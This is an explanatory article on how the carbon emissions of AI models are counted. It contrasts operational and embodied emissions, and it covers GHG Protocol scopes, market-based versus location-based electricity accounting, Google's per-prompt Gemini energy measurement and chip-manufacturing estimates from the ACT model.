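# Operational and embodied carbon emissions of AI models: what each covers and why most inference estimates count only operational emissions

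## What do operational and embodied emissions cover, and where do accounting rules put them?

The data centre servers that run artificial intelligence (AI) models cause two kinds of greenhouse gas emissions. Operational emissions come from using the servers, because power stations burn fuel to supply much of their electricity. Embodied emissions come from making the servers (mining metals, etching chips and assembling the machines), transporting them and disposing of them. Many studies also count emissions from building the data centre as embodied.

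Analysts measure both operational and embodied emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e. Methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases that chip factories use trap more heat per kilogram than carbon dioxide, so analysts convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a hundred years.

Training is the computing that produces a model. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, such as a question typed into a chatbot. For large models, both run mostly on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The system boundary of a footprint is the list of activities it counts. Two careful estimates for the same query can differ simply because one includes chip manufacturing and the other counts only electricity use.

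### One server, from the mine to the scrapyard

Google's TPU v5e machine is a good example because Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe its life stage by stage in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*. They work at Google and had the company's own design and power data. The machine consists of a host tray (an ordinary server board with a central processor and memory) and two trays with four TPU chips each.

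Making a TPU machine starts with mining and refining the raw materials. A chip factory then builds the processors and memory on silicon wafers, using a lot of electricity. It also uses fluorinated gases, some of which escape when the factory's abatement equipment fails to destroy them. Other plants package the TPU with stacks of fast memory, mount the packages on circuit boards, and add heatsinks, fans and a metal case. Schneider and colleagues estimate the total emissions for one machine, up to the factory gate, at 2,277 kg of CO2e.

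Embodied emissions also include those from transport and from constructing the data centre. The TPU trays go by road to an airport in Asia, fly to a hub in the United States, and then go by road to the data centre. Metal parts of the host tray cross the ocean by ship. Transport adds 471 kg of emissions. Construction emissions come from producing the building materials and installing the power and cooling systems. Google spreads them over twenty years and divides them among its machines according to the energy each one uses.

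Operational emissions come from running the hardware and the site that houses it. By far the largest source is the electricity that powers and cools the hardware. Smaller sources are the diesel burned in the site's backup generators and the refrigerant that leaks from its air conditioning.

Schneider and colleagues assume that the machine is used for six years, after which it goes to reuse or recycling. Recyclers collect the steel, aluminium and copper, shred the circuit boards and recover gold and silver from them. Emissions at this stage count as embodied, even though they occur after the machine's years of use. Recovered metal can also reduce the need for new mining. The Google team estimated that this could offset up to 4% of the embodied emissions, but chose not to count this reduction.

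An emission is usually embodied if it would still have happened had the machine stood unplugged in the data centre for six years. For cooling, the emissions from making a chiller are embodied and those from powering it are operational. Refrigerant leaks are an exception to the test, because they count as operational by convention even if the chiller would have leaked a little while unplugged.

Schneider and colleagues leave some emissions out of both totals. They exclude emissions from getting fuel to a power station, such as methane leaks from gas production and diesel burned in coal mining, and from generating the electricity that the grid loses on the way to the data centre. These emissions result from use, so they belong with the operational ones. The study also excludes racks, network equipment, separate storage machines, and the phone or laptop on which a user reads the answer. Its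 figures come close to a full account of one machine and its share of a building, but they don't cover all the equipment an AI service needs.

### Training and inference are a separate split

Training and inference each have both operational and embodied emissions. Both use electricity, which accounts for the operational emissions, and both occupy hardware, whose manufacture and disposal account for the embodied emissions. The distinction between operational and embodied emissions is therefore separate from the one between training and inference, and combining the two gives four categories.

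| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational emissions** | Electricity, cooling and other site emissions while the hardware produces a model | Electricity, cooling and other site emissions while the hardware answers requests |
| **Embodied emissions** | The share of making, shipping, housing and scrapping the hardware that corresponds to its training work | The share of making, shipping, housing and scrapping the hardware that corresponds to its work on requests |

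Embodied emissions from training are easy to overlook but can be substantial. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Schneider and colleagues calculate that this much computing on Google's TPU v4 machines would cause about 107 tonnes of CO2e. Electricity accounts for 82 tonnes, after credit for Google's purchases of clean power, and the other 25 tonnes are the training run's share of the hardware's embodied emissions.

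A query also has operational and embodied emissions, in far smaller amounts. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the emissions from manufacturing a GPU among its jobs by time. A job that occupies the GPU for a thousandth of its working life is assigned a thousandth of its embodied emissions, whether it trains a model or serves users. They present this as a simple approach and say the best method of attribution is an open research problem.

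Not everyone uses "embodied" this way. In *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query*, Kron (2026) first defines the embodied footprint conventionally, as the emissions from producing hardware. But under the heading "Embodied emissions", Kron estimates the emissions from training OpenAI's GPT-4, divides them by the number of queries the model answered, and calls the result embodied emissions per query. Most training emissions come from electricity, which belongs in the operational row of the table.

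There is some logic to calling training emissions "embodied". In trade and construction, "embodied carbon" means everything emitted in making a good, and a trained model is something that people make. Training also resembles hardware manufacturing in that it happens before the first query, so analysts have to spread its emissions over all the queries that follow. Fernandez and colleagues spread both for that reason, but keep them as separate terms in their formula. If the two are merged, a reader may take a per-query "embodied" figure like Kron's to be the share from chip manufacturing and conclude that manufacturing has been accounted for, when most of the figure is training electricity.

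The term "life cycle" is also ambiguous. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, found that some AI papers use it for training and inference alone, while others include manufacturing, buildings and disposal. The review sorts the field into eight stages, from making hardware to decommissioning it, and most of the research it covers concerns training and inference. A paper with "life cycle" in its title may therefore count only emissions from electricity use, so readers need to check its stated system boundary.

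### Product accounting: life cycle assessment

Analysts normally measure the footprint of a product or service with life cycle assessment (LCA). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards for it. Fernandez and colleagues explain that ISO 14040 sets out the conceptual framework and ISO 14044 the technical requirements. The analyst first sets the goal and the system boundary, then lists the materials, energy and wastes that cross the boundary, and converts them into impacts such as warming. In the last stage, interpretation, the analyst tests how complete the data are and how sensitive the result is to them, and identifies which part of the life cycle contributes most to the impacts.

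Everything in an LCA refers to a functional unit, a stated quantity of what the system provides. For a company that develops models, it could be a set of trained models, and for a user, a batch of processed queries. Schneider and colleagues use one AI computer installed in a data centre as their functional unit, so they exclude racks and network switches. They then divide the computer's emissions by the arithmetic it performs, which lets them compare an old chip with a faster new one. Results are hard to compare without a fixed unit. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of the energy figures that OpenAI and Google have published for their chatbots, where it is unclear what workloads the two companies measured.

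Life cycle assessment (LCA) spreads the embodied emissions from manufacturing hardware over the service the hardware delivers. If a machine lasts six years, LCA assigns about a sixth of its manufacturing emissions to each year and a smaller share to each query, though how to set that share is a separate problem. Spreading emissions this way lets an LCA compare those from manufacturing with those from electricity use on the same basis.

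### Company accounting: the three scopes

Corporate sustainability reports follow different rules, set by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership convened by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The rules cover a company's emissions over one year and sort them by who controls the source.

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain Accounting and Reporting Standard*, known as the Scope 3 Standard, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys from others. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, in fifteen categories that range from purchased goods to investments.

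The emissions from making one chip can fall under all three scopes. Fluorinated gas that escapes from a chip factory is Scope 1 for the factory's operator, and emissions from generating the electricity the factory buys are Scope 2. (TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reports that Scope 2 makes up about half of its emissions, according to Schneider and colleagues.) When a cloud company buys the finished server, both are counted again in the cloud company's Scope 3, under category 2, capital goods.

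The scope of emissions from electricity likewise depends on which company is reporting them. Emissions from a gas-fired power station are Scope 1 for the generating company and Scope 2 for the company that uses the electricity to run a data centre. If a software firm owns no servers and pays the cloud company to run a model, it reports those same emissions under Scope 3, category 1 (purchased goods and services), because it has bought a service. For that firm, all the data-centre emissions from the model, both operational and embodied, are Scope 3.

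The GHG Protocol deliberately allows this overlap because each company in the chain can cut the emission in a different way. Its example is a household appliance: the power company can burn cleaner fuel, the user can run the appliance less wastefully, and the manufacturer can design a better one. Because of the overlap, the Scope 3 figures of several companies must not be added together to get a total.

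For a company that owns its servers and runs its own data centre, the stages of a server's life fall as follows.

| Activity | Operational or embodied | Where the company reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, chip fabrication, server assembly | Embodied | Scope 3, capital goods |
| Delivery of the server by a freight company | Embodied | Scope 3, upstream transportation |
| Construction of the data centre | Embodied | Scope 3, capital goods |
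| Electricity for computing and cooling | Operational | Scope 2 |
| Backup diesel, coolant leaks | Operational | Scope 1 |
| Extraction of power-station fuel, losses on the grid | Operational, though many studies omit it | Scope 3, fuel- and energy-related activities |
| Recycling or disposal by a contractor | Embodied | Scope 3, waste |

"Scope 3" is a poor synonym for "embodied" because it also includes some operational emissions. It covers business travel and staff commuting too, which are unrelated to servers.

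The rules also allow companies to omit emissions from hardware manufacturing. A company that follows only the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard must report Scopes 1 and 2 but can choose what, if anything, to report under Scope 3. If it also adopts the Scope 3 Standard, it must include capital goods, such as servers, or disclose and justify the omission.

A company that leases its servers reports their emissions under category 8, upstream leased assets, unless it already counts the servers' energy in Scopes 1 and 2. The minimum boundary of category 8 covers emissions from the energy the servers use, and reporting the emissions from making them is optional. So a company that leases its servers might not report their manufacturing emissions, even though a company that bought identical servers would.

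### Two figures for the same electricity

Electricity from a grid cannot be traced to a particular source, but companies can sign contracts with wind and solar farms or buy certificates that represent the clean attributes of a unit of generation. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance Executive Summary* describes two methods of accounting for Scope 2 emissions in these circumstances.

Location-based accounting multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emission rate of the local grid, regardless of the company's contracts. Market-based accounting uses the emission rate of the electricity the company has chosen to buy through contracts. If the company has made no choice, it should use the "residual mix", the average emission rate of electricity that no other customer has claimed. A company that operates in a market with such contracts must report both figures, and it can choose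 which to use for its targets.

A certificate transfers an emission rate, which the company applies to its own electricity use, whereas a carbon offset represents tonnes of emissions that a project is supposed to have avoided. Schneider and colleagues point out that the rules let a company match certificates to its electricity use over a whole year, within a market as wide as the United States and Canada. A company can thus count solar power from a summer afternoon against the electricity that a server drew on a winter night a thousand kilometres away. For this reason, they regard the location-based figure as more conservative and use it to compare the energy consumption of different machines. They also report the market-based figure because it gives companies credit for clean power they have paid for.

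The choice also affects how large embodied emissions look relative to operational ones. A cloud company's contracts lower the market-based figure for its own electricity but don't change the chip factory's emissions. The same server will therefore have a larger embodied share in a market-based footprint than in a location-based one.

### Why hardware counts in full in the year of purchase

The GHG Protocol and LCA differ most in how they treat time. In financial accounts, a company that buys a server writes off its cost over several years. Under the Scope 3 Standard, however, companies "should not depreciate, discount, or amortize" the emissions from producing capital goods, and should count them all in the year of acquisition.

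The GHG Protocol words this rule with "should", which it uses for recommendations, rather than "shall", which it uses for requirements. Schneider and colleagues read the rule more strictly and write that corporate accounting does not allow amortisation. The difference is probably small in practice, because the Standard defines category 2 by what a company acquired during the reporting year and sets the minimum boundary at all emissions up to the point of receipt. This leaves little room for a company to spread those emissions over several years.

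For the TPU v5e machine, the company's inventory would show 2,277 kg for manufacturing in the first year and nothing in the following five. An LCA would spread the same total over the machine's six-year lifetime, or about 380 kg per year.

Across a whole fleet, the gap between the two methods depends on growth. If a company buys the same number of identical machines every year, the methods agree once the oldest machines begin to retire, because the yearly shares for all the machines in use then add up to the manufacturing emissions of one year's purchases. If purchases grow, the inventory reports more emissions than an amortised account. For example, if purchases grew by 37% a year, and each machine lasted six years and had the same manufacturing emissions, the inventory would report about 1.9 times as much from hardware manufacturing.

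That growth rate comes from Google's recent experience. Google reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell by 2%. The operational figure is market-based, so it accounts for Google's clean-power contracts. Total emissions still rose by 18%, the largest annual increase the company has reported. The main reason was AI hardware manufacturing, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). ESG Dive reports that Scope 3 emissions rose by 25%, and quotes Google's explanation that the rise came mostly from hardware manufacturing, its logistics and data centre construction. Under the capital goods rule, the 2025 total includes the full manufacturing emissions of machines that will run into the 2030s.

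Such a report doesn't show how a server's lifetime emissions split between operational and embodied. Google's *Alphabet FY2025 Environmental Indicators Assurance Letter* lists 8.98 million tonnes of CO2e for capital goods and the use of sold products combined. Purchased electricity accounts for 2.8 million tonnes by the market-based method, or 15.1 million by the location-based method. The combined figure is therefore about three times the market-based electricity figure, but only about 60% of the location-based one. Neither ratio applies to a server, because the combined figure includes several years' worth of hardware and an unknown amount for consumer products, while the electricity figures cover a single year of everything Google does, AI or not.

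Schneider and colleagues found the same discrepancy in Google's earlier numbers. In their life-cycle assessment, manufacturing accounted for about 25% of AI hardware's emissions, using market-based accounting for electricity, while hardware manufacturing made up about 32% of the emissions Google reported for 2023. They say the largest cause is the treatment of capital goods, and another is the wider boundary of a corporate report, which includes phones and other consumer devices.

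These rules are being revised. GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July that it and ISO will merge their corporate standards into one, with a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. The merger covers the Corporate Standard, the Scope 2 Guidance, the Scope 3 Standard and ISO 14064-1, ISO's standard for company inventories. The future of the two electricity methods is undecided. Respondents to a consultation on Scope 2 disagreed about the purpose of the Scope 2 figure, and the GHG Protocol is considering whether to offer several reporting approaches.

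## How are the operational emissions of a query calculated?

To calculate a query's operational emissions, analysts multiply the electricity it uses by the emissions from generating each unit of that electricity. The usual formula has three terms:

Operational emissions = equipment energy × PUE × grid carbon intensity

Equipment energy is the electricity the servers use to answer the query, usually given in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour runs a 100-watt television for 36 seconds. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Multiplying equipment energy by PUE adds the query's share of the electricity used for cooling and lost in power conversion. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses another 0.2 Wh for every watt-hour the equipment uses. Grid carbon intensity is the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 1,000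 Wh, of electricity.

The same formula works for any computing job. Morrison, Smith and Strubell applied it to the development of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). They measured each GPU's power more than once a second, then multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, and by the data centre's PUE of 1.2. For the final training runs, this gave about 1.95 million kWh. The local power company's electricity had a carbon intensity of 332 g/kWh, so the runs emitted about 647 tonnes.

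For a commercial chatbot, equipment energy is usually the hardest term to find. Outsiders can look up a typical PUE and a published carbon intensity for the grid, but they can't measure the electricity the company's servers use.

### Estimates from chip specifications and token counts

Without a meter, an analyst can estimate the energy a query uses from the amount of computing needed to answer it. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter (a number learned in training) that the model uses for that token.

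Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes an answer of 500 tokens. That takes about 10¹⁴ operations. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at a tenth of that speed, would need one second. If the chip and its share of the server draw 1,000 watts, generating the answer uses about 0.28 Wh. At 30% of the chip's top speed, it would use about 0.09 Wh.

The result depends on the size of the model, the length of its answers and how busy the chips are, details that companies often don't disclose. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several estimates. In 2023, the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a GPT-3.5 prompt used about 3 Wh, assuming a model with 175 billion parameters and Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for a typical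 ChatGPT prompt, assuming about 100 billion active parameters and the newer H100 chips. Because the two estimates assume different models and hardware, the tenfold gap doesn't mean that either calculation was wrong.

Measuring the energy removes the need to guess how much power the chips draw, which varies widely with the work they do. Morrison and colleagues report that in one stage of Olmo 3's training, the H100s that generated text drew about 600 watts each, while the H100s that updated the model drew only 130–220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for the text. An estimate that assumed full power throughout would have greatly overstated the second group's energy use.

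A measurement on a test machine can be a poor guide to a commercial service's energy use. Services usually process many prompts together in a batch, which gets more work out of the chips for the power they draw. Some benchmarks run a single prompt at a time, which makes results easier to compare but tends to raise the energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues found two measurements of the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, that differed by a factor of six. One implied about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other about 0.28 Wh.

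### Google's measurement of Gemini prompts

Elsworth and colleagues work at Google, so they could measure the energy used by the servers that answer real users. Their study covers text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. They identified every model used to serve the assistant, including the supporting models that classify prompts, route them or rank answers. They then found the machines running those models and recorded the power drawn through each machine's power supplies.

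The study adds up the energy for every machine and every hour:

Total energy = sum of (average machine power × time allocated to the model × PUE)

Machine power here covers both the accelerators and the host board that feeds them data. The allocated time includes periods when the machine is idle. Google keeps spare machines running to handle surges in traffic and take over when other machines fail, and it counts their energy in the service's total energy use.

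To see where the energy goes, the team calculates two parts separately:

Idle energy = sum of (idle power × idle time)

Overhead energy = sum of (average machine power × time allocated to the model × (PUE − 1))

The team subtracts both from the total to get the energy used by active machines, which it splits between accelerators and host in proportion to the power each draws. It then divides every part by the number of prompts served over the same period, which is at least a day.

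The median prompt used 0.24 Wh. The study also gives the breakdown for the tenth of data centres with the lowest average energy per prompt.

| Energy per median prompt (Wh) | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.24** | **0.17** |

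The team used the second column to imitate a typical benchmark, which measures only busy accelerators. Leaving out the host, the idle machines and the overhead lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh per prompt, and choosing the most efficient sites lowers it to 0.10 Wh. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, call this narrower result "an optimistic scenario at best".

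Both results are operational and leave out manufacturing, but they differ by a factor of 2.4 because one counts more of the operation than the other. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 Wh, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that he gave no method or boundary. Readers therefore can't tell whether his figure is comparable to Google's 0.24 Wh figure or its 0.10 Wh figure.

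Analysts who have measured only the chips' energy use can multiply it to estimate the total energy a query uses. Google's breakdown implies a multiplier of about 1.7 for the energy of the active accelerators. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy in its estimates, and Morrison and colleagues used two factors that together multiply the energy by about 2.1. The multipliers differ partly because Google's data centres have a low PUE, about 1.1, and partly because the three cover somewhat different equipment.

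### What the 0.24 Wh leaves out

Google's estimate covers the AI computer and the data centre services that support it. It excludes the external networks that carry a prompt to Google and the user's phone or laptop, because Google doesn't control them. It also excludes the network inside the data centre as negligible for a text prompt, though Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, notes that Google's paper gives no number to support this. Training and data storage are excluded too.

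Mytton also points out that the study covers only text. The 0.24 Wh figure therefore doesn't include the energy used to analyse files or generate images and video, which many people now ask assistants to do. It also excludes Google's other AI products, such as the AI answers in its search engine.

Google calculated its median energy per prompt by ranking models rather than individual prompts. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from most to least efficient, and counted through their prompts in that order until it reached the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model that served the halfway prompt.

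The median energy per prompt can be far from the mean. Suppose a small model serves 40% of prompts at 0.10 Wh each, a medium one serves 35% at 0.24 Wh, and a large one serves 25% at 2 Wh. If the prompts are ranked by energy use, the middle one is served by the medium model, so the median is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.62 Wh. Google chose the median because a few prompts with very long text, or to models that are rarely busy, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The median is a good choice for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying Gemini's median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would probably underestimate its total energy use. Without the percentiles that Mytton asks for, nobody outside Google can say by how much.

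The figure also becomes outdated quickly. According to the study, the median prompt in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, 33 times as much energy as in May 2025. Most of the reduction came from changes to the models. Models have changed again since May 2025, so 0.24 Wh is best treated as a well-documented measurement for that month.

### From watt-hours to grams

Elsworth and colleagues convert the energy to emissions by multiplying it by Google's average grid carbon intensity for the previous calendar year. The 0.24 Wh already includes PUE, so PUE is not applied again. In 2024, the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted an average of 345 g/kWh, which is the location-based factor. Google's purchases of clean power reduced this by 251 g/kWh, to a market-based factor of 94 g/kWh.

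The paper publishes only a market-based result for the prompt, but it gives both emission factors, so the location-based result can also be calculated. The market-based factor gives 0.00024 kWh × 94 g/kWh, or about 0.023 g. The location-based factor gives about 0.083 g for the same electricity, 3.7 times as much.

The study then adds 0.010 g for Scopes 1 and 3, based on Google's life cycle assessment of its hardware. This amount is the same in both columns of the table below.

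| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 94 | 345 |
| Emissions from electricity (g) | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Scopes 1 and 3 (g) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Total (g) | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Share from Scopes 1 and 3 | about 30% | about 11% |

Switching from the market-based to the location-based factor nearly triples the total and cuts the share from Scopes 1 and 3 by almost two-thirds, even though the server, model and prompt are the same. Manufacturing might therefore seem to deserve serious attention in the market-based column but look minor in the location-based one.

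The embodied share of Google's total must be somewhat below 30% or 11%, because the 0.010 g includes Scope 1 emissions, such as those from backup diesel, which are operational. The paper doesn't report how much of the 0.010 g is Scope 1.

The choice of emission factor also affects how fast emissions appear to have fallen. Elsworth and colleagues report that a prompt's electricity emissions fell 47-fold in a year. That combines the 33-fold cut in energy with a drop in the market-based factor from 135 to 94 g/kWh. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 g/kWh, so using it would give a reduction of about 35-fold. By either method, most of the reduction comes from using less electricity.

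The paper appears to give the wrong emissions figure for the narrower method. At 94 g/kWh, 0.10 Wh of electricity produces 0.009 g, but the results table gives 0.016 g. That matches 0.17 Wh, the total for the most efficient sites with the host, idle machines and overhead included, so the calculation probably used that total by mistake. This doesn't affect the main result of 0.03 g.

Mytton thinks market-based accounting is justifiable for an average over Google's worldwide fleet, but would like location-based emissions reported too. Without them, he writes, critics can too easily accuse the company of hiding emissions in its accounting. A location-based figure for the whole fleet would still be an average. A prompt answered on a coal-heavy grid causes more emissions than one answered beside a hydroelectric dam, and the 345 g/kWh figure doesn't distinguish between them.

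### Power-station exhaust, or the whole supply chain?

Published carbon intensities for the same grid can differ because some include only the gases released when a power station generates electricity. Others, known as life cycle factors, also include emissions from extracting and transporting the fuel and building the power station. A wind farm counts as zero in the first kind of factor but has a small positive value in the second, because making its steel, concrete and turbine blades causes emissions.

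Google's emission factors appear to leave out emissions from supplying fuel, since Elsworth and colleagues define market-based emissions as those from the generating sources. The hardware assessment behind their Scope 3 figure leaves out fuel supply too, so the prompt's footprint doesn't include those emissions.

Omitting supply-chain emissions matters more when the emission factor is low. Adding 20 g/kWh for the supply chain, for example, would raise the location-based factor by 6% and the market-based one by 21%. A company that buys a lot of wind and solar power has a market-based factor close to zero if the factor counts only power-plant exhaust, even though building the wind and solar farms caused emissions.

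For a data centre, the emissions from building a power station count as operational, because the data centre's share of them depends on how much electricity it uses. Its embodied emissions come from its own servers and buildings. An analyst can therefore combine a life cycle grid factor, which includes power station construction, with an estimate for server manufacturing without counting anything twice.

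### The dispute over hourly matching

The rules behind the market-based factor may change. Under the current guidance, companies should match clean-power certificates to their electricity use "as close as possible" in time, which in practice allows annual matching. From October 2025 to January 2026, the GHG Protocol sought comments on a revision that would have required large companies to match them hour by hour. The revision would also have required the clean power to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to where the company uses electricity.

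Suppose a data centre uses 100 kWh by day and 100 kWh by night, and its owner buys certificates for 200 kWh of solar power, all generated by day. With annual matching, its market-based emissions are zero. With hourly matching, half the certificates would not count, and the electricity used at night would be assigned the emission rate of power that nobody else has claimed. For a company like Google, hourly matching would probably raise the market-based emissions of a query even if its servers used the same electricity.

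The consultation on the proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes support for hourly matching as low. Only 22% of respondents strongly favoured it, and 12% among businesses, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents feared that the cost and paperwork would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Many also argued that the market-based method records what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses.

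Supporters replied that a closer match would make the reported figure more accurate and direct money to new clean power when and where companies need it. Their argument is stronger if the figure is meant to reflect the electricity a query used. The objection about cost matters more if the figure is mainly meant to reward companies for buying clean power.

The proposal would also require companies to use the most precise emission factor, for both place and time, that is free, public and from a credible source when they apply the location-based method. Respondents were split on this requirement. An AI company could have to replace a yearly average for a large region with a more local or even hourly figure, which would make a query's location-based emissions depend more on where and when the company runs it.

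According to Trellis, the GHG Protocol's standards board assigned its technical working group the work on alternative approaches in July 2026, and the group was to meet again in September. The GHG Protocol had expected to publish the new Scope 2 rules in 2027, but the merger with ISO's standard has pushed them back to late 2028. KPMG advises companies to keep reporting under the current standards until then.

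Some companies will have to publish hourly information sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported in November that SBTi's new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks its clean energy this way, using certificates that record the hour of generation.

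## How are the emissions from making AI hardware estimated?

Analysts have to estimate the emissions from making an AI accelerator because they come from mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines in several countries, and no single company can measure them all. The quickest way is to multiply the chip's area by typical emissions per square centimetre. A life cycle assessment (LCA) takes longer because the analyst has to list every part of the machine and assign emissions to each one, either from the manufacturer's records or by taking the machine apart. Both approaches depend on how much electricity and gas chip factories use, which the factories rarely publish in detail.

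### Inside a chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a layer of material, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat these steps until the wafer carries billions of transistors and the wiring between them.

*ACT* (Gupta, Elgamal and colleagues, 2022) estimates that these machines use 0.8–3.5 kWh of electricity per square centimetre of chip. Processes that make smaller transistors tend to use more, because they need more complex printing steps such as extreme ultraviolet lithography. The resulting emissions depend on how the fab's electricity is generated, as with a data centre.

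Fabs also use fluorinated gases to etch wafers and clean the machines. *Embodied Carbon Accounting through Spatial-Temporal Embodied Carbon Models* (2023) lists sulphur hexafluoride, nitrogen trifluoride and two fluorocarbons among these gases. A kilogram of sulphur hexafluoride causes more than 20,000 times as much warming over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so even small leaks matter. If a fab's abatement equipment destroys 99% of the gas instead of 95%, the fab releases a fifth as much.

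Producing the silicon, chemicals and metals that the fab buys causes further emissions, which Gupta and colleagues estimate at about 0.5 kg of CO2e per square centimetre.

Some of the chips on every wafer don't work, and the share that do is called the yield. The fab uses electricity, gas and materials to make the faulty chips too, so analysts divide the emissions per chip made by the yield. If only half the chips work, each working chip is assigned the emissions from making two. Large chips usually have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect that ruins the whole chip, and AI accelerators are among the largest chips on the market.

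An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with wires running vertically through the silicon. A separate factory makes the stacks, often in a different country. A packaging plant then mounts them next to the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects the two. Because each stack contains several chips, making the memory can cause more emissions than making the processor.

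### ACT: an estimate from the area of the chip

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Harvard and Meta, built the Architectural Carbon Modeling Tool (ACT) so that engineers could compare the emissions of different chip designs early on. Its formula for the emissions per square centimetre of a processor is:

CPA = (CI × EPA + GPA + MPA) ÷ Y

The table below defines the symbols and gives example inputs. The chip is about the size of the processor in Google's TPU v4, which is just under 6 cm². The other inputs are illustrative values from within ACT's published ranges.

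| Symbol | Meaning | ACT's range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI | Carbon intensity of the fab's electricity (kg/kWh) | 0.03–0.7 | 0.5 |
| EPA | Electricity per area (kWh/cm²) | 0.8–3.5 | 2 |
| GPA | Emissions from gases per area (kg/cm²) | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2 |
| MPA | Emissions from materials per area (kg/cm²) | about 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | Yield | 0–1 | 0.8 |

Electricity contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 kg per square centimetre. Adding gases and materials gives 1.7 kg, and dividing by the yield gives about 2.1 kg. For 6 cm², the total is about 13 kg.

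With the yield fixed at 80%, ACT's lowest inputs would give about 5 kg for this chip and its highest about 26 kg. If only the fab's electricity changed, to a clean source emitting 0.03 kg/kWh, the result would fall to about 6 kg.

ACT estimates the emissions from making memory from its capacity, at up to 0.6 kg per gigabyte. The TPU v4 has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which would add at most 19 kg. ACT also adds 0.15 kg for packaging each chip. The processor and its memory therefore come to roughly 32 kg.

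Users of ACT should calculate CPA from the inputs rather than use the range in the paper's table of parameters, 0.1–0.4 kg per square centimetre. That range must be a mistake, since materials alone account for about 0.5 kg per square centimetre.

Gupta and colleagues describe ACT's results as a lower bound because the model leaves out emissions from building the fab and its machines. *ECO-CHIP* (2023) identifies two more weaknesses. ACT uses the same packaging figure regardless of how large the package is or how hard it is to assemble, which is a poor fit for an accelerator with several memory stacks on an interposer. It also leaves out the silicon wasted at the edge of the wafer, where a complete chip doesn't fit.

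The ACT paper compares its estimates with Apple's product reports. For the chips in an iPhone 11, ACT estimates 17 kg of emissions, while Apple's figures imply 23 kg. For those in an iPad, the figures are 21 kg and 28 kg. ACT is about a quarter lower in both cases, but the Apple-based figures are also estimates, because they assume that chips cause 44% of each device's manufacturing emissions, the average across Apple's products.

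An LCA isn't automatically more accurate than ACT, because its database may be out of date. Gupta and colleagues give the example of the Fairphone 3, a smartphone whose LCA used data for 32-nanometre chips to represent a 14-nanometre processor.

*Architecture Carbon Tool v3* (Lee, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of ACT, which Meta researchers developed. This version adds newer data on chip manufacturing and covers more parts, such as circuit boards and metal cases. It is intended for rough comparisons between designs, and the paper recommends a full LCA when a company needs a precise figure that auditors can check.

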